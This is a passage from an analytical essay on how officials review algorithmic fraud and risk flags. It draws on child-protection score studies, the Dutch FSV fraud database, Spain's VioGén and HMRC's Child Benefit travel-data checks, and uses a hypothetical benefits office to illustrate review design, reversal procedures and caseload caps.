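*Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits a stereotype and doubting it when it does not. A reviewer might accept a flag on a recent immigrant but look for an innocent explanation for the same flag on a retired teacher. The reviewer's findings would then be unequal even if the software flagged both groups fairly.

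Fear of blame usually pushes officers towards upholding flags. If an officer rejects a flag and the claimant turns out to have committed fraud, an auditor can ask who cleared the case. An officer who upholds a false flag can blame the software, and may never learn of the mistake if the claimant does not appeal. Lack of time adds to the pressure, because accepting a flag is quicker than investigating it.

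Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments. Participants assessed teachers after receiving a performance prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This is reassuring about algorithms in particular, but people may also rely too much on experts.

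The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from migrant backgrounds. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the officials may also have guessed what the experiment was about.

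People also seem to prefer advice that confirms their own view. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Good advice will therefore do little to correct officers like these when their intuition is wrong, although they can still correct bad advice when their intuition is right.

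### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best field evidence on how staff treat wrong scores. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

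For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw incorrect scores, though most were only slightly off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Staff did not follow the screen blindly. Among reports displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, and around 30 per cent of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. More than half of the investigations into the underscored reports led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of investigations into the others.

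The evidence that staff corrected false alarms is weaker. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest band of scores, there was no similarly clear sign that they corrected scores that were too high. One possible reason is that a caller's account can reveal a danger missing from the database but can seldom show that a child is safe. Staff may also fear blame if a child dies after a report goes uninvestigated. The weaker evidence on false alarms matters for benefits, where the flag is normally an allegation that something is wrong.

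These figures need some care because many of the wrongly labelled reports probably had fairly high scores even after correction, so staff may have had good reason to investigate them. The "correct" score is also only what the model would have produced from the right inputs. The tool's first version predicted both new hotline reports and removals. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county's human services department (2024) explains that it later dropped new reports as an outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

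People sometimes correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland on sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Trials of child-protection scores

The strongest evidence that a score can improve human decisions comes from a Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. By design, half the families were in a comparison group, for which the tool's screen stayed blank. For the other families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home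 within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams recorded it in at least 73 per cent of cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records. Access to the score reduced injury admissions by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time. A combined index of harm, which included injuries, also fell, and the statistical evidence for that fall was somewhat stronger.

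The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Their discussion notes suggest that this was because staff paid more attention to what had changed in the family, since the score already summarised the history they would otherwise have had to look up. The model did not include the current allegation, so the team always had important information that was missing from the score.

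Black children with low scores were investigated disproportionately often, but much less so when teams had the tool. This result is tentative because only 170 of the children in the trial were recorded as Black.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found much smaller effects from a tool very similar to the Colorado trial's. Vaithianathan had led the development of the Colorado tool. The study used records from another large county in the western United States, where a technical limit meant that teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and made little difference to high-risk ones, and the effects faded even as staff appeared to use the tool more. The estimates are less secure than a randomised trial's because unreliable timestamps prevented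 a clean comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before the launch.

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. They found a larger response at the top of the scale.

| Study | How staff saw the score | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call workers saw it, and needed approval to override some high scores | Investigations followed the score more closely |
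| Grimon and Mills | Teams could consult it after hearing the report | Same number of investigations, but less harm to children |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Team leaders saw a number and a colour | Fewer investigations of low-risk reports, fading over time |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors saw it with the usual records | More foster placements and services at the highest predicted risk, and fewer later maltreatment referrals |

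### Why the results differ

Access to other information is probably the most important difference. Child-protection staff could hear the allegation and search the records themselves. In Allegheny County, the original records were still correct when the score was wrong. A benefits officer who sees only the score and a draft letter has nothing to compare the score with.

Reviewers' experience may also matter. The Allegheny staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its launch would do as well. An office that introduces a flag today could get good results from its current reviewers but worse ones in ten years, when none of its reviewers has worked without the flag.

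Overriding the score was also easier in Colorado, where staff could ignore it without consequences, than in Allegheny, where they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. Among reports that met the criteria for that label, Allegheny investigated 58 per cent before the launch and 71 per cent afterwards. The approval rule may explain part of the rise, but staff still declined to investigate about a third of the reports that displayed the label.

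The studies also measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared decisions with a corrected score, whereas Grimon and Mills looked at children's health. In Colorado, access to the score had no detectable effect on new reports or removals, so a study that measured only those outcomes could have missed the improvement in children's health. None of the four studies examined benefit reviews, where a false alarm can lead directly to a debt.

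### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence suggests people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them. Reviewers often follow a tool's bad advice, and when they override the tool, they can make its results less accurate or less fair.

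Green's second objection is that, if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe. The agency can then adopt software that it could not otherwise justify, and blame the official who signed off on the decision when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and then to submit that case to public review. Even where a law requires meaningful human involvement, an agency needs evidence that its reviewers provide it.

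A good reviewer adds information the model lacks. Colorado is the best example, because only the reviewers there had heard the allegation in each case. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, although they had to simulate the algorithm's decisions because the law did not allow it to decide a family's case by itself.

This is a convincing argument against full automation, but it does not refute Green's argument. The Colorado teams had other information, training and the freedom to disagree, and researchers tested whether the arrangement helped. An agency with none of these cannot cite the trial as evidence that its own reviewers will catch mistakes.

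### Designing the review

Reviewers can read the file and record a provisional view before they open the score. This limits anchoring and lets the office measure what the score adds. Suppose reviewers change their view in 30 of 200 cases after seeing the score, and an independent recheck finds that 12 changes were right and 18 were wrong. Showing the score would then have caused six more errors than it prevented. This approach takes extra time, and reviewers may defend their first view. If the queue holds only flagged cases, reviewers will also guess that each file has a flag, so the office should mix in some unflagged ones.

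Alternatively, the screen can show the discrepancy and leave out the score. Unlike a score of 87, "Declared savings £3,000; bank balance £19,400" gives Pike's reviewer something to ask about. Presentation can affect decisions even when the risk is almost the same. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above the point where the label changed from orange to red. Teams investigated more of the reports with the red label, but most of the other colour boundaries had no effect, so this evidence is only suggestive.

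A statistical model's score may involve no single discrepancy that the office can show, but the office can list the records that most affected the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing the inputs might have exposed Allegheny's software fault, or persuaded staff to trust the summary and stop checking the original records. A link to each original record would help prevent that overreliance.

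Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a rule that staff should normally investigate high-risk reports unless they give reasons not to. The rule would stop staff from ignoring a useful tool, but in a benefits office it would make upholding a false flag easier than rejecting it. Requiring a reason for both choices removes that difference. The reason for upholding should name evidence other than the flag, so "score above threshold" is not enough. Staff may start pasting in stock phrases, so somebody needs to read a sample of the reasons. Managers should also protect an officer who rejected a flag for sound reasons and turned out to be wrong.

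For serious steps, a second reviewer can decide the case without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. If each reviewer wrongly upholds 20 per cent of false flags and their mistakes are independent, both will uphold only 4 per cent. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's mistaken conclusions and agrees with nine in ten of them, both will uphold 18 per cent. Two people reading the same incomplete file can easily make the same mistake, so the real figure will usually be above 4 per cent even when the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's conclusion. The office also needs a third person to settle disagreements. Otherwise, if each reviewer independently upholds 90 per cent of real problems, requiring both to agree would miss 19 per cent of them.

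These measures help little if reviewers are rushed. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, child-protection teams had an hour for up to four reports, or about 15 minutes each. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's observation that reviewers of automated decisions often have tight schedules and many cases. The office should therefore measure how long a proper review takes and limit the number of flags so that reviewers have that long for each one.

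If a review at Westmere takes 25 minutes, reviewing the 6,500 flags from its lower threshold takes about 2,700 hours. A reviewer who spends 360 hours a quarter on files can review about 860 flags, so Westmere needs seven or eight reviewers. At the higher threshold, with 1,980 flags, it needs two or three. If it has only three, it should use the higher threshold, or leave some flags unreviewed and let payments continue, rather than cut each review to ten minutes.

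### Planting known false flags

An office can plant false flags among real ones by copying closed cases that an independent officer has confirmed were correct, changing the names and other identifying details, and adding a flag of the kind its software produces. Pike's case would be a good one to copy. The office then adds the copies to the ordinary queue over several weeks.

Reviewers must be able to get the evidence that disproves each flag in the same way as in a real case. If the original claimant supplied a letter only when asked, a member of the test team should supply it when the reviewer asks. Only the reviewer's final finding counts, because asking for more information is not a mistake. The office must block letters and payment changes for these test cases and delete the cases from its training data afterwards.

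Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. The office should plant cases with real problems as well as cases with false flags, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score if all the planted flags were false.

Suppose that Westmere plants 50 false flags and its reviewers uphold 35. They have wrongly upheld 70 per cent. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent, but even the lowest of those figures is bad. Westmere also plants 50 real problems, and the reviewers uphold 45, or 90 per cent. The effect of their review on the odds that a flagged claim is wrong is:

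odds after upholding = odds before × (share of real problems upheld ÷ share of false flags upheld)

The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.3. If the reviewers treated Westmere's 6,500 flagged claims in the same way, they would uphold 1,440 of the 1,600 wrong claims and 3,430 of the 4,900 right ones. Thousands of hours of human review would raise the share of wrong claims only from 25 per cent of those flagged to 30 per cent of those upheld. For 95 per cent of upheld claims to be wrong, the reviewers could uphold only about 1.5 per cent of false flags, which is less than one of the 50.

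The test can also help to find the cause. Suppose Westmere had randomly chosen 25 of the false flags to appear with a score and 25 to appear with only the discrepancy. If reviewers upheld 22 with the score and 13 without it, Westmere would have good reason to remove the score from the screen, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 80. It would still have to deal with the 13 false flags that reviewers upheld without seeing a score. It could look for selective adherence by giving different reviewers the same file under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. This would need more than 50 files, because a smaller but still serious gap could easily go unnoticed.

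The results are much less informative about individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share the 50 false flags equally, each sees only five, and a reviewer who upholds four of them could just be unlucky. Using the test for discipline would also encourage staff to look for planted files instead of examining every case properly.

After a result like 35 out of 50, Westmere should stop acting on these reviewers' findings until a changed process has passed a new test. It should also reopen the real cases they have recently upheld, since about seven in ten of those claims may have had nothing wrong with them.

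## Matching every step up with a way back down

Reopening a wrongly upheld case does not fix everything, because the finding will have affected other records. Suppose Westmere had found against Nora Pike in May. Its debt team would have started collecting, another benefits office might have copied the result, and her name could have gone onto a list of suspected fraudsters. An officer who later reversed the finding would have corrected only the original case record, leaving the other three unchanged.

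An office can prepare by pairing each step up in its written procedure with the step that reverses it. For the step up, the procedure states what triggers it, what evidence it needs, who can authorise it and how long it can last. For the reversal, it states the trigger, authoriser and deadline, the people the office must tell and the records it must correct. If nobody can fill in the details of the reversal, the office is not ready to take the step up.

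### Westmere's two-way table

In this table, a *referral* sends the case to fraud investigators, and a *listing* puts the person's name on a register that other public bodies can search.

| Step up | Trigger | Evidence | Authoriser | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The banks' list and the claim form disagree about savings | Both records | Software, under a rule that a named manager approved | Until the next quarterly list |
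| Review | The flag reaches the front of the queue | The flag statement and the whole file | Team leader | 10 working days |
| Contact | The file does not explain the difference | A specific question that only the claimant or a third party can answer | Reviewer | 30 days, including reminders |
| Hold | The office would probably lose the money by waiting | Evidence about this claimant beyond the flag | Named senior officer | 10 working days |
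| Finding | The facts meet the legal test | Independent evidence on each condition | Officer with authority to decide entitlement | The benefit periods it names |
| Referral | Signs that the claimant meant to mislead | The finding, plus evidence of what the claimant knew | Second officer from another team | 6 months |
| Listing | A court convicts the claimant of fraud | The court record | Head of the fraud unit | 2 years |

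The way down from each step looks like this:

| Step to undo | Trigger | Authoriser | Deadline | People to tell | Records to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The flag expires, or the file explains it | Software at expiry, any reviewer before then | Same day | Every body that received the flag | Mark the flag "expired" or "cleared" |
| Review | The reviewer finds no open question | Reviewer | Same day | Anyone who knew of the review | Add the explanation to the file |
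| Contact | The evidence answers the question | Reviewer | 5 working days | The claimant and anyone the office asked for evidence | Record a false positive |
| Hold | The time limit passes, the doubt goes or the claimant is in hardship | Software at the limit, any reviewer before then | Payment the same day | The claimant | Remove the suspension marker and pay the arrears |
| Finding | New evidence, an office mistake or a successful appeal | Any officer who can make findings, or a tribunal | 10 working days | The claimant, debt collectors and offices that used the finding | Replace the finding, cancel the debt and change the training label |
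| Referral | The investigator finds no evidence of intent | Investigator | 5 working days | The claimant, the reviewer and any police force involved | Delete the suspicion marker |
| Listing | The listing expires or a court quashes the conviction | Any officer on the register team | 1 working day | Every body that copied or searched the entry | Delete the entry and all copies |

Pike's case went up as far as the contact step. Westmere confirmed her letter of appointment on 8 May and told her the result on 12 May, within the deadline. Another office would need different numbers, but it should keep the table's rule that moving a case back down never requires someone more senior than moving it up did.

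### Expiry and the Dutch fraud list

A flag should expire unless someone renews it, because a busy office will otherwise leave it in place. Staff should have to recheck the record behind a flag before renewing it. At Westmere, the new bank list provides this check every quarter, so a flag disappears once the balance has fallen below the limit.

The Dutch tax authority's fraud database, FSV, grew to about half a million entries on at least 244,273 people, according to *Belastingdienst, Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), a report by the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Some entries recorded proven fraud, while others came from anonymous tips or from algorithms that picked out tax returns. One employee said that staff disbelieved nine in ten tips of the "my neighbour has a big car" kind but registered every tip.

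For a time, employees who entered returns in bulk ticked the "fraud" box for everyone, assuming it would have no effect. One of them explained that about 80 per cent of these returns had needed a correction because people could not prove the expenses they had claimed. Failing to prove an expense is not fraud, and the other 20 per cent of returns had needed no correction.

People stayed on the list even after an investigation had cleared them. Two of the main departments that used FSV generally did not record the results of their investigations in it, so entries still showed suspicions that staff had disproved. Users could not erase entries. Senior staff could only hide them from view, which they did about 4,000 times in nearly seven years, mainly for mistakes such as duplicates. A written time limit has little effect unless the software applies it. The tax authority set a retention limit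 of seven years, and later twelve for most entries, but had no program to enforce it. On 27 February 2020, the day it switched FSV off, it erased 52 per cent of the entries as too old.

People on the list could face closer checks, and the tax authority automatically refused some of them a payment plan for their debts because they were listed. Some employees could see that a person was in FSV but not why. Most people on the list didn't know they were on it, so they could not ask for a correction. When a tip led the office to question someone, its letter would mention information it had obtained without revealing that somebody had reported that person. Protecting informants is a good reason to withhold their names, but the office could still have told people what they were suspected of.

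In April 2022, the data protection authority fined the finance minister €3.7 million over the tax authority's use of a system called FSV (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). A year later, the junior finance minister told parliament that the tax authority should never have used the system (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023).

### Clearing a case and keeping it clear

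A reviewer who has read the file should be able to clear the flag without a supervisor's approval. Suppose Westmere's reviewers can settle 300 cases a week in the claimant's favour, but a supervisor has to countersign each one and has time for only 200. The number of people still under suspicion after a reviewer had found nothing wrong would grow by 100 a week. Requiring a countersignature would also push reviewers towards upholding flags, as Allegheny County's approval rule may have done.

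A reviewer might clear a friend's case or accept a weak excuse. Westmere can deal with this by having somebody else recheck 15 of the 300 cases, chosen at random, after the claimants have had their answer. If the recheck turns up something the reviewer missed, the office can reopen the case on that basis.

Otherwise, a cleared case should stay closed unless the facts change. Without this rule, the software would flag Pike again in June for the same reason as before, because the new bank list would show about the same balance, perhaps a little more as her brother's pension keeps arriving. A rule that ignored only the exact figure of £19,400 would fail as soon as the pension came in. Westmere should instead record that £16,400 in this account belongs to her brother. The software would then flag Pike again only if the balance passed £32,400 or if her appointment to manage his affairs ended.

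### Telling everyone who received the flag

The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software sent an alert about a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Reviewers dismissed the alert as false within two minutes, but armed police still came.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the alert, which went out at 7:04. Three safety officials had examined and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The alert was based on a doubtful image, but the first officer, who arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, was responding to a report of a suspicious person with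 a weapon. Police held four Black teenagers at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them, according to a complaint summarised on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page.

According to The Banner, a local news outlet, the state's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened the link on a phone and enlarged the picture, which can make it easy to miss a cancellation sent as a separate text message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had finished searching the grounds. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training twice a year.

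The district said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended. That is defensible for the image review, since the software is meant to send doubtful images to a reviewer and the reviewers judged this one correctly. But fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so cancellation was the normal outcome and the district should have designed the notifications around it. The principal had no role in judging the image and received the alert only "for awareness purposes".

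One remedy would be to send these notifications only after a reviewer has confirmed the alert, but in a real shooting a two-minute delay could matter a great deal to people in the building. It would be safer for the cancellation to replace the picture on every recipient's screen, and for the police dispatcher to check the alert's current status before sending anyone. The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

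A benefits office has more time, but its flags reach more organisations. It should log each body that receives a flag, since it cannot send a clearance to recipients it doesn't know about. Dutch tax staff exported FSV entries to spreadsheets, and the system kept no record of who had done so. Before launch, an office can send out a dummy flag, cancel it, and ask every recipient the next day whether the flag is still in their records.

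Some flags that affect the wrong person cannot simply be deleted, because the record behind them is accurate for someone else. The US terrorist watchlist contains people whom the government knows or reasonably suspects to be involved in terrorism, and a traveller with a similar name can face the same delays. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handles complaints through its Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). TSA's *DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* page invites applications from people who, for example, cannot print a boarding pass or keep being picked out by officers for extra screening.

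DHS TRIP is useful because it gives travellers a single place to complain. They seldom know which agency caused the trouble, so the programme passes each complaint to the right one. DHS explained that the airline screening system then uses the result when it compares passengers with the watchlist. Applicants get a seven-digit redress number and should give it whenever they book a flight, according to Virgin Australia's *Redress Number information*. The number distinguishes them from the person on the watchlist without changing that person's record.

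Having to give the number with every booking is a lasting burden on someone who did nothing wrong, and who could be stopped again if they leave it out. An airline screening system may need this because it identifies most passengers by name and date of birth. A benefits office already knows its claimants, so it can record "not the same person" in the data match and ask nothing more of them.

Redress can also be slow. DHS (2010) reported a median of 64 days to close a case, including the time applicants took to send their papers. That figure is old, but a wait that long is a reason for an office to lift any hold while a complaint about mistaken identity is open. Redress also doesn't cover every use of the watchlist. DHS TRIP deals with problems in travel, but GAO notes that agencies also use the watchlist for other decisions, such as issuing passports.

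### Restoring money and correcting the data

When an office clears someone, it should put them as close as possible to where they would have been without the flag. Repaying the withheld benefit is the easy part, but if a six-week hold also caused £45 in bank charges and a late fee on the rent, the claimant is still out of pocket for the office's mistake. The office should pay without requiring an application, since many people will not know they can ask. Australians got their Robodebt refunds only after others had gone to court. Some losses cannot be repaired, such as the vote a Texan missed before being reinstated.

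The office should also record each cleared case as a false positive in the data it uses to train later models. If it deleted all trace of Westmere's 4,900 false flags, the only flagged claims left in the training data would be the 1,600 that were wrong. A new model would then learn that this pattern always means a problem, although it did so only a quarter of the time. The Dutch tax authority used FSV in some of its models for estimating fraud by businesses, so an uncorrected suspicion could help produce another.

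If a flag expires before anyone has reviewed it, the office should mark the outcome as unknown, because nobody knows whether the flag was right. The office can keep false positives for training, without names or account numbers, and still remove the flag from the claimant's file, where staff might misread it years later.

### Domestic violence in Spain

These rules make it easier to clear a case, and in some fields a mistaken clearance can get somebody killed. Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a form, and VioGén rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme. Each level brings compulsory protective measures.

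In September 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the interior ministry in the case of a woman who had reported her husband and asked for protection. As del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts, the algorithm had rated her risk as low. Civil Guard officers changed this to "not appreciated", meaning no appreciable risk, without making further inquiries. Her husband later killed her. Those officers had the same power as front-line staff at Westmere, and they used it badly.

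Spain has since taken that power away. The current rules, in Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. Officers may raise the software's rating but not lower it, and the "not appreciated" level has gone. A rating can still come down when police reassess the case, which they must do on a schedule:

| Risk level | Next reassessment, if nothing new happens |
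|---|---|
| Extreme | Within 72 hours |
| High | Within 7 days |
| Medium | Within 30 days |
| Low | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |

Police must wait at least seven days before first reassessing some cases that the software marks as potentially lethal, so that the rating does not drop sharply during the most dangerous period. They can normally close a case only when the risk is low, no court order is in force and they have been in contact with the woman. If the risk was medium or higher at any point in the previous three months, the case must first stay under supervision for at least three months, ending with another assessment and, if possible, an interview. A new complaint or a breached order reopens a closed case at once. Officers can still see that a case once had the most serious warning after that warning has lapsed.

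VioGén and Westmere both set deadlines. If nobody acts in time, Westmere's hold ends and the claimant is paid, whereas in Spain the protection stays in place until somebody shows that it can stop. Both defaults make sense given the harm a mistake would do. An authority can use the earlier test for holding a payment to decide when to step down, by weighing the harm of stepping down wrongly against the harm of an unnecessary measure, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that releasing a £200 payment in error costs Westmere £20 it will never recover, while another week's hold costs an eligible claimant £60. Westmere should then release the money unless it is more than 75 per cent sure that the claim is wrong. If a mistaken step down in a violence case does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary month of monitoring, police should step down only when the chance of further violence is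 below about one in 1,000.

Another difference is that a benefit flag casts suspicion on the claimant, whereas a high VioGén rating gives a woman protection. The authorities can respect the interests of the man she has accused without lowering her rating. According to the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), an earlier guide for officers, a rating helps them decide what to do but never proves the facts she reported. The authorities can therefore protect someone on a weak indication, but punishment still requires a trial.

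Never lowering risk levels would also be dangerous, because careful de-escalation helps police protect the women in most danger. Europa Press' *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) reported 106,992 active gender-violence cases in November, of which 1,046 were at high or extreme risk. If every active case needed the weekly reassessment that high risk requires, police would have to complete about 15,300 reassessments a day, and the women in most danger would compete for attention with more than 100,000 others.

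Spain has not solved the problem of missed cases. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that eight victims had restraining orders when they died. Their deaths show that an order can fail to protect someone, but they don't show whether police had lowered those women's ratings too early. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the interior ministry has studied dozens of murders and attempted murders and is preparing new risk factors.

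Some benefit flags warrant a little of the Spanish caution. If Westmere suspects identity theft, it might require a check with the real person before it releases the money, but a disagreement about savings doesn't justify the same caution.

### Flagging no more cases than staff can clear

Deadlines for coming down mean nothing if nobody has time to meet them. Suppose Westmere's software flags 500 cases a week and its reviewers can close 300. The queue grows by 200 a week, and the newest case has to wait for everyone ahead of it:

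wait in weeks = cases waiting ÷ cases closed per week

| Weeks since the start | Cases waiting | Wait for the newest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | under 1 week |
| 3 | 600 | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 2,000 | almost 7 weeks |
| 26 | 5,200 | more than 17 weeks |

If a quarter of the flags are correct, as with Westmere's lower threshold, about 1,500 of the 2,000 people waiting after ten weeks have nothing wrong with their claims. By the third week, a new case waits ten working days. Any hold imposed from then on will expire before a reviewer opens the file, so it will leave the claimant without money and serve no purpose.

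Clearing a backlog is harder than preventing one. If Westmere cut its flags to 300 a week after ten weeks, the queue would stop growing, but the 2,000 cases already in it would remain. At 250 flags a week, clearing them would take 40 weeks.

Westmere closes 300 cases a week with or without a cap on flags, so a cap need not let more wrong payments go unnoticed. The extra 200 flags uncover no errors while they sit in the queue, and they leave more people waiting under suspicion. If the office raises its threshold so that only the 300 strongest cases are flagged, it should find more errors than by taking 300 of the 500 in order of arrival. Random audits of unflagged claims will show what the higher threshold misses.

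The cap should be lower than 300, because audits, appeals and reopened cases use the same reviewers. If those take a fifth of their time, Westmere can handle 240 flags a week. The cap should also leave some slack for illness and for weeks when the cases are difficult.

Police cannot cap reports of domestic violence in this way, since each one concerns a person who may be in danger. The authorities have to add staff until they can assess everyone. Spain has not reached that point. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units for assessing victims are overloaded in some places and do not yet exist in others.

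A benefits office chooses how many people to flag, so it can match that number to what its staff can review. Westmere could set its software to stop adding cases once 600 are waiting, which is two weeks' work, and to resume when the reviewers have caught up.

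## A worked case: UK Child Benefit and travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, let a queue like this build up in autumn 2025 while it was looking for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. Its staff realised around mid-October that something was wrong, but in the week starting 20 October HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. By the end of the month it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, most of whom turned out to be entitled to the money. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the programme from pilot to relaunch in enough detail to examine each step.

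### What the flag meant

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who receive £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants must normally live in the UK, and an absence of more than eight weeks usually ends entitlement (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). But HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying for years after a family emigrates.

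Airlines must send passengers' details to the Home Office before international flights. HMRC gives the Home Office a list of claimants, and the Home Office identifies those who seem to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing system holds no records of people arriving.

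A flag statement of the kind an agency should write before using a flag might have read:

This flag marks Child Benefit claimants when airline data list them on a flight out of the UK and contain no record of a return flight for at least 12 weeks. It does not show whether they boarded, whether they came home by ferry, train or road, or whether they can claim Child Benefit while abroad.

GB News' *HMRC warning* describes a mother who lost her payments over a flight she had missed because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Another family never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Tina Pearson, a childminder from East Yorkshire, had no passport and had not booked a flight, so the record was either wrong or somebody else's.

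The Irish border produced false flags more systematically. A family that flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home appeared in the data to have left the UK for good. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 eligible. The flag's precision there was about 10 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent elsewhere.

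Even a real absence does not always end entitlement. Crown servants posted overseas can still claim, and so can some people covered by the Withdrawal Agreement, the Brexit treaty that protects certain people who had already moved between the UK and the EU.

### The 2024 pilot

The law that allowed HMRC to use the travel data also required a pilot. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It dropped 79 after basic checks, for instance because the claimant had died or was already under enquiry, which left 4,183 to investigate.

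Experienced staff then searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the person had kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence. This takes some judgement, because a company director or someone with a workplace pension can appear in the records while living abroad. They cleared 527 people, whose payments continued. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

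That is a precision of 54 per cent for the travel data alone and 61 per cent after the payroll check. HMRC compared the second figure with the 50 per cent it usually achieved in Child Benefit enquiries. An earlier ministerial answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* page, put the number of eligible people at 933, which would make the precision 74 per cent. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarises a letter from November 2025 in which HMRC was still claiming that nearly three-quarters of the enquiries had found non-compliance. Successful challenges or corrected records could explain why 478 more people were later counted as eligible.

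Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough idea of the problem's scale. About 1.1 per cent of the 200,000 were flagged and found ineligible, which would be roughly 77,000 claims in the whole caseload, close to HMRC's forecast of 75,000 over five years. However, HMRC investigated only people flagged by the travel data, so the pilot could not show how many emigrants the data missed.

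### What changed before the rollout

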